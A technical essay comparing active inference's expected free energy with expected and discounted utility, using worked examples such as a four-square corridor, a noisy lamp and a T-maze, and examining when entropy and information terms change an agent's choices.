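# Expected free energy, risk-sensitive utility and discounted expected utility, and when the entropy terms can be dropped

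## Decision problems, discounted utility and preferences written as probabilities

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators. In this theory, an agent chooses what to do by minimising expected free energy, a score that adds entropy and information terms to expected utility. The older and simpler standard in decision theory, stated as a slogan in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

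Discounted utility and risk-sensitive utility are two variants of that standard. Economists and control engineers usually discount when choices follow one another in time, giving later rewards less weight. Risk-sensitive utility passes the total reward through an exponential function before averaging, which makes an agent risk-averse or risk-seeking. We can write all these objectives for the same decision problem and check where they rank actions the same way.

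### A corridor with four squares

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) contains a small example that can illustrate most of the definitions. Four squares stand in a row from west to east, and the third is the goal. An agent can try to move EAST or WEST. The move works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent goes the opposite way. If a wall blocks the movement, the agent stays where it is.

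This is nearly a complete Markov decision process, which has a set of states (here, the squares), a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. To complete the example, suppose that each arrival on the goal square gives a reward of 1 and that the agent keeps moving afterwards.

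The agent's usual aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. If we treat the discounted sum as the utility of a whole history, this aim is discounted expected utility. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. For problems with a fixed last step there is no such need, and Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, set γ to 1.

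An agent does not have to compare every possible future to find the best action. Let V(s) be the highest expected discounted sum that it can get from state s. Then V satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\right].$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. For the corridor with γ = 0.9, the solution is V = 4.36, 4.90, 4.45 and 4.95 for squares 1 to 4. The goal, square 3, is worth less than its neighbours because the reward comes on arrival, and an agent already there has to leave before it can arrive again. The best move from the goal is east, because the wall keeps the agent one step from the goal if its return from square 4 fails. A failed return from square 2 would put it on square 1, two steps away.

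If the number of steps is fixed, the agent can solve the problem by backward induction. It finds the best last action for every state, uses the resulting values to find the best second-to-last action, and continues back to the present.

The result in either case is a closed-loop policy, a rule that makes each action depend on the state the agent has reached. An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions. If the agent starts on the goal and has to be back there after two moves, no open-loop plan does better than "EAST, then WEST", which succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that observes its state before the second move can always head for the goal, so it succeeds with probability 0.90.

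In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to collect reward, a "policy" is a closed-loop rule, but in active inference the word usually means an open-loop plan, which is a sequence of future actions. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) describes an agent that selects such a sequence, carries out only its first action, and selects again at the next step. The agent therefore responds to what it observes, but it scores each sequence as if it were going to follow it to the end.

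### Acting without seeing the state

If the agent can tell whether it is on the goal but cannot tell squares 1, 2 and 4 apart, the corridor becomes a partially observed Markov decision process. This adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o) that gives the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

Reacting to the latest observation alone would mean doing the same thing on all three empty squares. The agent does better to keep a belief state b, a probability for each state given everything it has done and seen. After action a and observation o it updates by Bayes' rule,

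$$b'(s')\propto O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

If the agent starts on one of the three empty squares with equal probability, its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). After it moves EAST, but before it looks, its prediction is (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300). If it then doesn't see the goal, it sets the third entry to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, which gives (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second EAST and still no goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the agent is fairly sure it is against the eastern wall.

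A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's past that bears on its future. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore treat the beliefs themselves as the states of a new, fully observed process, with its own Bellman equation:

$$V(b)=\max_a\left[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b')\right].$$

This equation has no separate reward for information. Reading a sign is worthwhile only if it leads to better actions later, and the second sum includes that benefit.

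Open-loop planning discards the benefit of observing. After the first EAST, an open-loop planner carries the belief (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300) forward as though no observation would ever arrive. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) calls this way of projecting beliefs open-loop. A closed-loop planner allows for two branches. With probability one third it will see the goal and know where it is, and with probability two thirds it will hold the belief (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). The weighted average of these two beliefs is the open-loop belief, but the closed-loop planner can act differently in each branch.

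### Expected utility and the independence axiom

The standard justification for averaging utilities goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, though Maskin (2015), in *Normative vs. Positive Models*, notes eighteenth-century precursors. The procedure, as Quiggin (2002) summarises it in *Expected utility*, is to attach a number to each outcome and take the mean. The theorem that justifies it concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities. If the ranking meets certain conditions, the outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

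Three of the conditions are fairly mild: the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences contain no cycles, and no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Independence is a stronger condition. It requires that whatever two gambles share does not affect the choice between them. If the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, it must also prefer a gamble that yields L with probability p and some third lottery N otherwise to a gamble that yields M with probability p and N otherwise.

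It follows that value is linear in probabilities:

$$U(pL+(1-p)M)=p\,U(L)+(1-p)\,U(M).$$

Under the independence axiom, an agent that likes tea and coffee equally must be just as content to let a coin decide between them. If it would pay a penny for the coin toss because it likes not knowing, it violates the axiom. Expected utility is linear in probabilities but need not be linear in money. An agent whose utility grows ever more slowly with wealth, as it can with exponential utility, will turn down fair bets and still satisfy every axiom.

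The theorem fixes utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Doubling every utility, or adding 12 to each, changes no ranking. That freedom disappears when preferences are written as a probability distribution.

### Entropy, divergence and the preference distribution

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is:

$$H(Q)=-\sum_x Q(x)\ln Q(x).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A move in the corridor that works with probability 0.9 has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats. Entropy is not linear in probabilities, since a fair coin toss between two different certain outcomes has an entropy of 0.693 nats, although each outcome on its own has zero.

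The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,C)=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{C(x)}.$$

If Q is (0.9, 0.1) and C is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats. Exchanging the two distributions gives 0.511, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions agree, and it is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under Q but zero probability under C. It also equals the average of −ln C under Q, minus the entropy of Q, which in the first calculation is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

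Active inference needs a distribution C because its agents compare the future they predict with a future they prefer. Da Costa and colleagues build one from a reward function like this:

$$C(s)=\frac{\exp(\beta R(s))}{\sum_{s'}\exp(\beta R(s'))}.$$

Here the reward depends only on the state, and β > 0 sets how sharp the preferences are. In an example with three states, the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1.

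| Reward R | C at β = 1 | C at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.186 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.9933 |

An extra half unit of reward multiplies the preference by 1.65 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 10. As β grows without limit, all the probability concentrates on the best state, or spreads evenly over the best states if several tie. As β approaches zero, the distribution flattens. For a sequence of states, Da Costa and colleagues multiply the values of C at each step, which puts the undiscounted sum of rewards in the exponent.

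Preferences written as probabilities can also be converted back into rewards. In a maze example, van Oostrum and colleagues give observations of reward, no reward and loss the weights 3, 2 and 1. Taking logarithms, with β = 1, turns these into rewards of 1.10, 0.69 and 0. These preferences are over observations, whereas those of Da Costa and colleagues are over states, but the two are equivalent if the agent sees the state directly.

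Since ln C(s) is βR(s) minus a constant, an agent that maximised only the expected value of ln C would rank actions by expected reward, whatever the value of β. β would only set the unit of utility, which is arbitrary in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. If the agent's objective also includes an entropy term, β can affect its choice, because entropy is measured in nats and β sets how many nats a unit of reward is worth. Doubling every reward can then change the agent's choice too.

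### Where active inference came from

Friston's theory starts from the idea that living things survive by keeping their sensations within a hospitable range. Early models ran in continuous time, and *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) connects the later move to discrete decision processes with the many neuroscience experiments that offer a series of separate choices. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) proposed that agents minimise the divergence between the final states they can reach and those they believe they should occupy, which they pointed out means maximising expected utility plus an entropy. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, then made expected free energy central, with expected utility and information gain as its two parts. The theory's proponents present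 expected utility as a special case and claim that it describes people less well. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* reports that a model with both entropy and utility explained more of the variance in choices than utility alone in 21 of 24 subjects, though the overall difference was small (R² of 0.81 against 0.78). A utility maximiser can still have reason to seek information, since the closed-loop policies of Kaelbling and colleagues seek it whenever it will improve later actions. The broader complaint in *Regimes of Expectations*, that utility-based accounts miss the value of resolving uncertainty, therefore goes too far if it means that a utility maximiser never has such a reason. The disagreement is over whether information has value when the agent will never use it.

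## Expected free energy and its different entropy terms

Expected free energy gives an action credit for the information it will bring, whether or not the agent ever uses that information. This credit is easy to miss because active-inference papers write expected free energy in several ways, and entropies appear in it with opposite signs.

Expected free energy is named after variational free energy, which measures how badly an agent's beliefs fit the observations it has already made. Barp, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) explain in *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* that expected free energy resembles an average of variational free energy over observations the agent has not yet made.

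To score an action a one step ahead, the agent needs a prediction Q(s|a) of the hidden state after the action, a sensor model P(o|s) that gives the probability of each observation o in each state, and a preference distribution C. The first two give a prediction of the observation, Q(o|a) = Σₛ P(o|s)Q(s|a), and, by Bayes' rule, the belief Q(s|o,a) that the agent would hold after seeing o.

### Three ways to write the score

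Suppose the agent's preferences are over states. Multiplying them by the sensor model gives a joint preference over states and observations, C(o,s) = P(o|s)C(s). Expected free energy is then the average of ln Q(s|a) − ln C(o,s), and it splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
G_S(a)&=\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s|a)}\left[\ln Q(s|a)-\ln C(o,s)\right]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}\left[\ln Q(s|a)-\ln C(s)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s|a)}\left[\ln P(o|s)\right]\\
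&=D_{KL}\left(Q(s|a)\,\|\,C(s)\right)+\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}\left[H[P(o|s)]\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The divergence term measures how much the predicted states differ from the preferred ones. Active-inference papers call it "risk", but economists use that word differently. The remaining term, ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observation given the state.

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) writes the same quantity as an expected energy minus an entropy, where the energy is −ln C(o,s) and the entropy is that of the predicted states. This form shows more clearly than the divergence that uncertainty about the future state lowers G, so the agent values that uncertainty.

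Many models put the preferences over observations instead. The ambiguity stays, and the divergence now compares predicted with preferred observations:

$$G_O(a)=D_{KL}\left(Q(o|a)\,\|\,C(o)\right)+\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}\left[H[P(o|s)]\right].$$

van Oostrum and colleagues start from an expression that looks quite unlike this one,

$$G_O(a)=-\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|a)}\left[\ln C(o)\right]-I(a),\qquad I(a)=\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|a)}\left[D_{KL}\left(Q(s|o,a)\,\|\,Q(s|a)\right)\right].$$

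Here I(a) is the information gain, the average distance between the agent's belief before and after it looks. The expected value of ln C(o) plays the part of expected utility. Both expressions carry the same symbol because they are the same number. By Bayes' rule the ratio Q(s|o,a)/Q(s|a) equals P(o|s)/Q(o|a), so

$$I(a)=\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s|a)}\left[\ln P(o|s)-\ln Q(o|a)\right]=H[Q(o|a)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}\left[H[P(o|s)]\right].$$

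Information gain is therefore the entropy of the predicted observation minus the ambiguity. Substituting this into van Oostrum and colleagues' expression gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|a)}\left[\ln C(o)\right]-H[Q(o|a)]+\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}\left[H[P(o|s)]\right],$$

and the first two terms are exactly the divergence of Q(o|a) from C(o). The proof assumes nothing about the environment or the preferences. It does assume that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, so an agent with only approximate beliefs can get different answers from the two expressions.

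### A lamp that is right 80% of the time

A pump behind a locked door is equally likely to be running or stopped. A lamp outside shows green for running and red for stopped, and it is right 80% of the time. The agent's preferences are 0.7 for green and 0.3 for red. What is the expected free energy of looking at the lamp?

Green and red are equally likely, so the entropy of the predicted observation is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The lamp is equally noisy in both states, so the ambiguity is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500 nats. The information gain is the difference, 0.193 nats. This is less than the 0.693 nats a perfect lamp would give, because the agent still assigns a probability of 0.2 to a stopped pump after seeing green.

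The expected log preference is 0.5 ln 0.7 + 0.5 ln 0.3 = −0.780. The information-gain expression gives G as 0.780 − 0.193. The divergence expression gives G as 0.087 + 0.500, where 0.087 nats is the divergence of the prediction (0.5, 0.5) from the preference (0.7, 0.3) and 0.500 is the ambiguity. Both equal 0.588 when calculated from unrounded terms.

### Preferences over states are a different matter

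The state form G_S does not in general equal G_O. To compare them we need preferences that belong together, so we start with C(s) and pass it through the sensor model, which gives C(o) = Σ P(o|s)C(s). Let C(s|o) be the belief about the state that Bayes' rule produces from C(s) when the observation is o. The divergence between the joint distributions Q(o,s|a) and C(o,s) can then be expanded in either order. If the state comes first, the sensor model appears on both sides and cancels. If the observation comes first, an extra term appears:

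$$D_{KL}\left(Q(s|a)\,\|\,C(s)\right)=D_{KL}\left(Q(o|a)\,\|\,C(o)\right)+\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|a)}\left[D_{KL}\left(Q(s|o,a)\,\|\,C(s|o)\right)\right].$$

The extra term is an average of divergences, so it cannot be negative. Adding the ambiguity to both sides gives G_S ≥ G_O. The cancellation works only if the prediction and the preference use the same sensor model. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) requires this shared model to specify an agent.

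In the pump example, a preference of 0.7 for a green lamp corresponds to state preferences of 5/6 for running and 1/6 for stopped, since 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7. The divergence over states is 0.294, so G_S is 0.794 and the two forms differ by 0.207.

Da Costa and colleagues, in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, replace the divergence over states with the divergence over observations by assuming that the extra term is close to zero. They recommend this for agents that do not yet know their own model. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, make the same replacement. The assumption holds when the observation reveals the state or when the predicted states match the preferred ones. It fails for the pump, where the extra term is larger than the information gain.

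The gap differs between actions, so it can affect which one is chosen. Suppose one repair guarantees that the pump will run and another leaves it running with probability 0.6.

| Repair | G over states | G over observations |
|---|---|---|
| Pump certainly running | 0.683 | 0.526 |
| Pump running with probability 0.6 | 0.653 | 0.544 |

The state form favours the unreliable repair, while the observation form favours the reliable one. The reliable repair makes the pump certain to run, but the noisy lamp still shows red a fifth of the time, so the predicted observations (0.8, 0.2) are close to the preferred observations (0.7, 0.3). The predicted states (1, 0) are further from the preferred states (5/6, 1/6). An agent that maximised only the expected log preference, whether over states or observations, would pick the reliable repair.

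Some preferences over observations also have no counterpart over states. With this lamp, no preference over the pump's state can give green a probability above 0.8. If an agent's preferred probability of green is 0.9, G_O is well defined, but no C(s) produces that preference.

### Four quantities that go by the name of entropy

The formulas above contain predictive entropy, ambiguity and information gain. Reinforcement learning adds a fourth quantity, policy entropy. All four appear in discussions of exploration, but they favour different actions.

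A standard test case helps to separate them. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, put a simulated mouse at the centre of a T-shaped maze. One of the two upper arms holds cheese, but the mouse does not know which. The lower arm holds a cue showing where the cheese is. The table below gives values, in nats, for four things that such a mouse might look at when the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right.

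| What the mouse looks at | Entropy of predicted observation | Ambiguity | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin toss | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A cue that is right 80% of the time | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| A cue that is always right | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

**Predictive entropy** is the uncertainty about an action's outcome. It enters G with a minus sign, so minimising G favours actions with unpredictable results. Spinning a roulette wheel with 37 pockets has a predictive entropy of 3.61 nats, far more than anything in the table. G_S contains the entropy over states, H[Q(s|a)], and G_O contains the entropy over observations, H[Q(o|a)]. Higher predictive entropy doesn't necessarily give an agent more options, since a gambler can't choose which pocket the ball lands in. Barp and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe maximising the entropy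 of future states as a way for an agent to keep its options open.

**Ambiguity** penalises a noisy sensor. Barp and colleagues compare its effect to someone who lost their keys at night looking first under the streetlight, because they can see clearly there. But a blank wall scores as well on ambiguity as a perfect cue, because it produces the same observation whatever the hidden state is. The wall is therefore a counterexample to Sajid and colleagues' claim that low ambiguity means outcomes are uniquely informative about the hidden state.

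This mistake affects how people explain the maze. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues say that their agent prefers the lower arm to the centre because the lower arm is less ambiguous. But as they describe their maze, an agent at the centre sees only its own location. Each state then determines the observation, so the ambiguity is zero everywhere. In van Oostrum and colleagues' maze, the agent also sees a cue at the centre that points left or right at random, which makes the ambiguity there 0.693.

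An agent learns equally little at the centre in both mazes, but the state form scores the two mazes differently. If the agent likes the centre and the lower arm equally, G_S over one step is the same for both places when the centre is blank, but favours the lower arm by 0.693 when the centre shows a random cue. The observation form favours the lower arm by 0.693 in both mazes, as long as the agent likes all the observations at both places equally. So the choice between the state and observation forms can decide whether a one-step agent goes to read the cue in the lower arm. Whether the centre is modelled as blank or as showing a random cue can also decide this, though most people would consider that detail trivial.

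**Information gain** rewards observations that change beliefs about the hidden state. The coin toss in the table scores zero because its entropy is all noise. Looking up which of a thousand equally likely numbers a machine has drawn scores 6.91 nats, even if nothing depends on the number. But the modeller decides what counts as a hidden state, so if the model includes the face of the coin in the state, looking at the coin scores the full 0.693 nats.

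When the agent is also unsure about its model, Da Costa and colleagues' *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* and Friston and colleagues' *Sophisticated Inference* both split information gain into "salience" (information about the current state) and "novelty" (information about the model's parameters). *Sophisticated Inference* illustrates the difference with a three-armed gambling machine. Either the left or the right arm raises the player's winnings, the other lowers them, and the middle arm shows which is which. Pulling the middle arm has salience because it reveals a hidden state. If the player instead has to learn each arm's probability of winning, pulling the left or right arm has novelty because each result refines the estimate. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair has no novelty, because the result doesn't change the agent's estimate of the odds.

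Van Oostrum and colleagues score a sequence of actions by adding up the one-step scores, which can count the same information twice. In their maze, an agent chooses among sixteen two-step plans, and plans with a lower G are more probable. The most probable plan, at 0.091, is to go to the cue and stay there. Going to the cue and then to one of the arms has a probability of 0.083. The second step at the cue counts the full 0.693 nats of information gain again, although the agent would have nothing left to learn. This does no harm, because the agent rescores its plans after the first move. Once it has read the cue, the information gain is zero everywhere, and it most probably goes to the arm with the reward.

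**Policy entropy** is the randomness of the agent's own choices. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t+\alpha H[\pi(\cdot|s_t)]\right],$$

where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and α > 0 sets how much reward a nat of randomness is worth. No single action can score well on this, since it is a property of the rule for choosing. A rule that presses one of four buttons at random scores ln 4 = 1.39 nats, even if all four buttons do the same thing and the result is certain. A rule that always spins the roulette wheel scores zero.

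The entropy of a path of states and actions is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy that the environment adds at each transition. Barp and colleagues list maximum-entropy reinforcement learning among the methods that minimise the divergence term, which is true only if the target distribution contains the environment's own transition probabilities. These then cancel from the divergence, and the only entropy left is the policy's. With a preference distribution built from rewards alone, such as C proportional to exp(βR), the environment's entropy stays in the divergence. When an active-inference agent scores a fixed plan, all the entropy in the divergence comes from the environment, because the plan leaves no choices open.

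Policy entropy does enter active inference, but outside G. Sajid and colleagues write the choice among plans as a minimisation too. If p(a) is the probability of picking plan a, the agent minimises

$$\sum_a p(a)\,G(a)-H(p),$$

and the solution is p(a) proportional to exp(−G(a)). That is the rule by which van Oostrum and colleagues' agent picks its plans. An agent that simply takes the plan with the lowest G uses the same score without any reward for random choice.

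### The special-cases picture

Active-inference papers often present older theories of choice as special cases of active inference. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, *Sophisticated Inference* and Barp and colleagues' chapter all include a version of the same diagram, which shows expected free energy reducing to a familiar objective as terms are removed.

Removing the preferences from G_O leaves only the information gain. Maximising it is Bayesian experimental design, which dates back to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and chooses the experiment expected to give the most information. Removing the ambiguity from G_S leaves the divergence between predicted and preferred states, and minimising this is called KL control in control engineering. If we remove both the ambiguity and the preferences from G_S, the agent maximises the entropy of future states. Removing the information gain from G_O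 leaves the expected log preference, which is an expected utility.

The algebra is right, but "reduces" could mean either that deleting a term from one formula gives the other, or that the term has no effect on which action an agent chooses. The second claim is much stronger, and it requires showing that the term is zero, or at least the same, for every available action.

Sajid and colleagues derive expected utility by assuming that the information gain is zero, and experimental design by assuming that the expected log preference is zero. The second condition is stricter than it needs to be, because an expected log preference that is the same for every action never affects a choice. For example, a uniform preference over two observations has an expected log preference of −0.693 whatever the agent does.

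In the pump example, the lamp is equally noisy in both states, so the ambiguity is 0.500 for every repair, and dropping it changes no ranking. The information gain is zero if a repair makes the pump certain to run, and 0.110 if the repair leaves it running with probability 5/6. The certain repair has the higher expected log preference, at −0.526 against −0.611. But the uncertain repair leaves the agent something to find out, which gives it the lower expected free energy over observations, at 0.500 against 0.526, so the agent chooses it. Deleting the information gain would reverse that choice. When the state is fully observed, the ambiguity is zero, but an uncertain transition still leaves an entropy term in G, so full observability alone does not reduce G to expected utility.

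Sajid and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of the maze. Three agents each completed 50 trials of two moves, with log preferences of 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for the wrong arm and 0 for everything else. An agent that entered either upper arm had to stay there, but it could leave the lower arm.

- The agent that minimised expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese in every trial.
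- The agent that maximised information gain went to the cue and then stayed there or returned to the centre.
- The agent that maximised expected utility was indifferent at first between the cue and the centre. If it happened to visit the cue, it went on to the right place, and otherwise it had to guess.

Sajid and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is suboptimal because it neglects informative cues. But their utility maximiser scored fixed sequences of moves, so it could not consider the closed-loop policy of visiting the cue and then entering whichever arm it indicates. An arm delivers the expected result with probability 0.98, so this policy has an expected utility of 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76, compared with zero for entering an arm at random. A utility maximiser that could consider this policy would visit the cue in every trial, with no information term in its objective.

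## What remains when the state is fully observed

The T-maze is hard because the mouse cannot see where the cheese is. Suppose instead that an agent sees its new state after every action, as in the corridor with four squares. This condition is stronger than zero ambiguity. In the maze with a blank centre, the ambiguity is zero even though a state with cheese on the left looks the same as one with cheese on the right. Under full observation no two states look the same, so we can write s in place of o throughout.

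When the state is fully observed, the different forms of expected free energy coincide. The ambiguity drops out of both G_S and G_O, and a preference over observations is a preference over states, so only the divergence of Q(s|a) from C(s) is left. The extra term that made G_S larger than G_O measures the difference between two beliefs about the state given the observation, and it is zero because both beliefs put all their probability on the observed state.

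If we build C from rewards as before, then ln C(s) = βR(s) − ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all states. Substituting this into the divergence gives

$$G(a)=\ln Z-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}[R(s)]-H[Q(s|a)].$$

Z is the same for every action. Minimising G is therefore the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}[R(s)]+\frac{1}{\beta}H[Q(s|a)],$$

which is expected reward plus a bonus for predictive entropy. The sharper the preferences, the smaller the bonus.

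For a sequence of actions, Da Costa and colleagues, in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, apply the same formula to whole paths of states, so the bonus is the entropy of the path. Because this takes a lot of computation to evaluate for every plan, they also give a simpler formula that adds up the divergences of the states at each step. The two can differ greatly. If an agent tosses a coin to decide which of two rooms to enter and then stays there, its path over ten steps has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The simpler formula counts the same toss at all ten steps, for a total of 6.93 nats.

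### Information about a question the agent has just raised

One might expect information gain to vanish along with the ambiguity, since the agent has no hidden state to find out about. It doesn't. Information gain is the entropy of the predicted observation minus the ambiguity, so under full observation

$$I(a)=H[Q(s|a)].$$

The information gain and the entropy bonus are the same number.

If an agent knows the transition probabilities, the information it gains by observing its next state is of no use in itself. The agent knows its state before it acts and will know it afterwards, whatever it does. It is uncertain in between only because its action has a random result. For example, tossing a fair coin creates 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and seeing how the coin landed removes the same 0.693 nats.

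Seeing the next state does help the agent choose its next move. But it gets to see the next state after every action, so this is no reason to prefer one action to another. The Bellman equation has also taken the benefit into account already. (An agent that still has to learn the transition probabilities is in a different position, since each result can improve its later choices.)

### Preferring a coin flip to either of its results

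Suppose two states, X and Y, have the same reward r. Going to either state for certain scores r, but a fair coin flip between them scores r + 0.693/β, because its entropy is ln 2. The agent therefore prefers the flip to either state for certain, and would give up as much as 0.693/β of reward for it.

The remaining entropy term can be large enough to change the agent's choice. With β = 1, a fair coin flip between two states of reward 0.5 scores 1.193, so the agent chooses it over a certain reward of 1, even though either outcome gives half as much reward. With β = 10, the flip scores only 0.569, and the agent takes the certain reward.

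No utility function over states can reproduce a preference for the flip over both of its results. The expected utility of the flip is the average of the utilities of X and Y, and an average cannot be greater than both. This holds even for a very risk-seeking agent, which will gamble for a chance at a better result than it could get for certain, because the flip offers no such chance.

The conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory comes from the independence axiom, and it takes five steps to show.

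1. When one gamble leads to another, G depends only on the final probabilities of X and Y.
2. The agent prefers the fair flip to X for certain, by 0.693 nats.
3. According to the independence axiom, this preference must survive if we replace each option by an even chance of that option and an even chance of Y.
4. After this change, the fair flip has become a 1/4 chance of X and a 3/4 chance of Y, while X for certain has become the fair flip. So the agent should prefer the uneven gamble to the fair flip.
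5. The uneven gamble has the same expected reward but an entropy of only 0.562 nats, so the agent prefers the fair flip.

The theorem's other conditions hold, because G gives every lottery a number that changes continuously with the probabilities.

### Can utility depend on the odds?

A defender of the objective can reply that reaching X for certain and reaching X by a coin toss are different outcomes. Some people enjoy suspense, and it's not obviously irrational to pay a little for it. If utility may depend on the distribution as well as the state, we can define

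$$U(s,a)=R(s)-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Q(s|a).$$

The average of U under Q equals the expected reward plus the entropy bonus. This agent values a state more if it was unlikely.

*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) reaches much the same conclusion from economics. It starts from an expected-utility agent with a limited deliberation budget, measured in nats, and concludes that the agent behaves like an active-inference agent in fully observed problems. But the derivation assumes the same preference distribution for every action. Under that assumption, Kuhn's equations imply that the utility must contain the term −ln P(s|a)/β, where P(s|a) is the probability of the state given the action. The derivation therefore gets the entropy bonus from utilities that already depend on these probabilities, not from ordinary utilities over states.

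The reply works. If the transition probabilities are known, the entropy of each transition is a fixed number for each state and action, so we can add it to the reward R(s,a) and solve the ordinary Bellman equation. This works for the entropy of the path, but not for the step-by-step formula, which takes less computation. Kuhn's "subsumption thesis" is that active inference contains expected utility as a special case. In this setting, one could equally call active inference a special case of reward maximisation with an unusual reward.

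Under this reply, however, the independence axiom no longer rules anything out. If an outcome includes the odds that produced it, the same trick gives a utility function for almost any way of scoring lotteries. The theorem's method of measuring utilities also fails, because it requires comparing each outcome with gambles over the others, and nobody can offer "X, reached by a one-in-two chance" as a certainty.

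Second, the agent's goals now depend on how the world works. If the coin is loaded, the same state, reached by the same action, has a different utility. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) call a reward extrinsic only if it depends on neither the transition probabilities nor the agent's own policy. By that definition the entropy bonus is not extrinsic, even though we can write it into R(s,a).

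The third drawback is that the bonus, like information gain, depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state includes the face of a coin in the agent's pocket, tossing the coin adds a bonus of 0.69/β, even though the toss affects nothing else. An agent with an ordinary utility over states would not care about the coin unless the modeller gave heads and tails different utilities.

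### Mixing one's own actions

The bonus is for randomness in the world once the agent has chosen its action. What if the agent supplies the randomness itself?

Suppose that one door always leads to X, another always leads to Y, and the rewards are equal. Each door then has a predictive entropy of zero. If an agent picks a door at random, its destination is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it receives the entropy bonus only if we average the outcome distributions over the doors before computing the entropy.

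Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, score each action separately and then average:

$$G=\sum_a\pi(a)\,G(a).$$

The recursive scheme of Da Costa and colleagues also averages in this way. Picking a door at random then scores the same as always using the left door. An average of scores can't be lower than the lowest score, so the agent never needs to choose at random, and the best policy is deterministic except where actions tie. Any randomness in its behaviour must come from the rule that turns scores into choices.

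The alternative is to work out the overall distribution of states first, Q̄(s) = Σₐ π(a)Q(s|a), and then take its divergence from C. This gives

$$D_{KL}\left(\bar Q(s)\,\|\,C(s)\right)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,G(a)-I(A;S),$$

$$I(A;S)=H[\bar Q(s)]-\sum_a\pi(a)H[Q(s|a)].$$

The mutual information I(A;S) between the action and the next state measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For the two doors, it is ln 2 if the agent picks at random, so mixing between the doors now gives the agent the same bonus as a coin toss.

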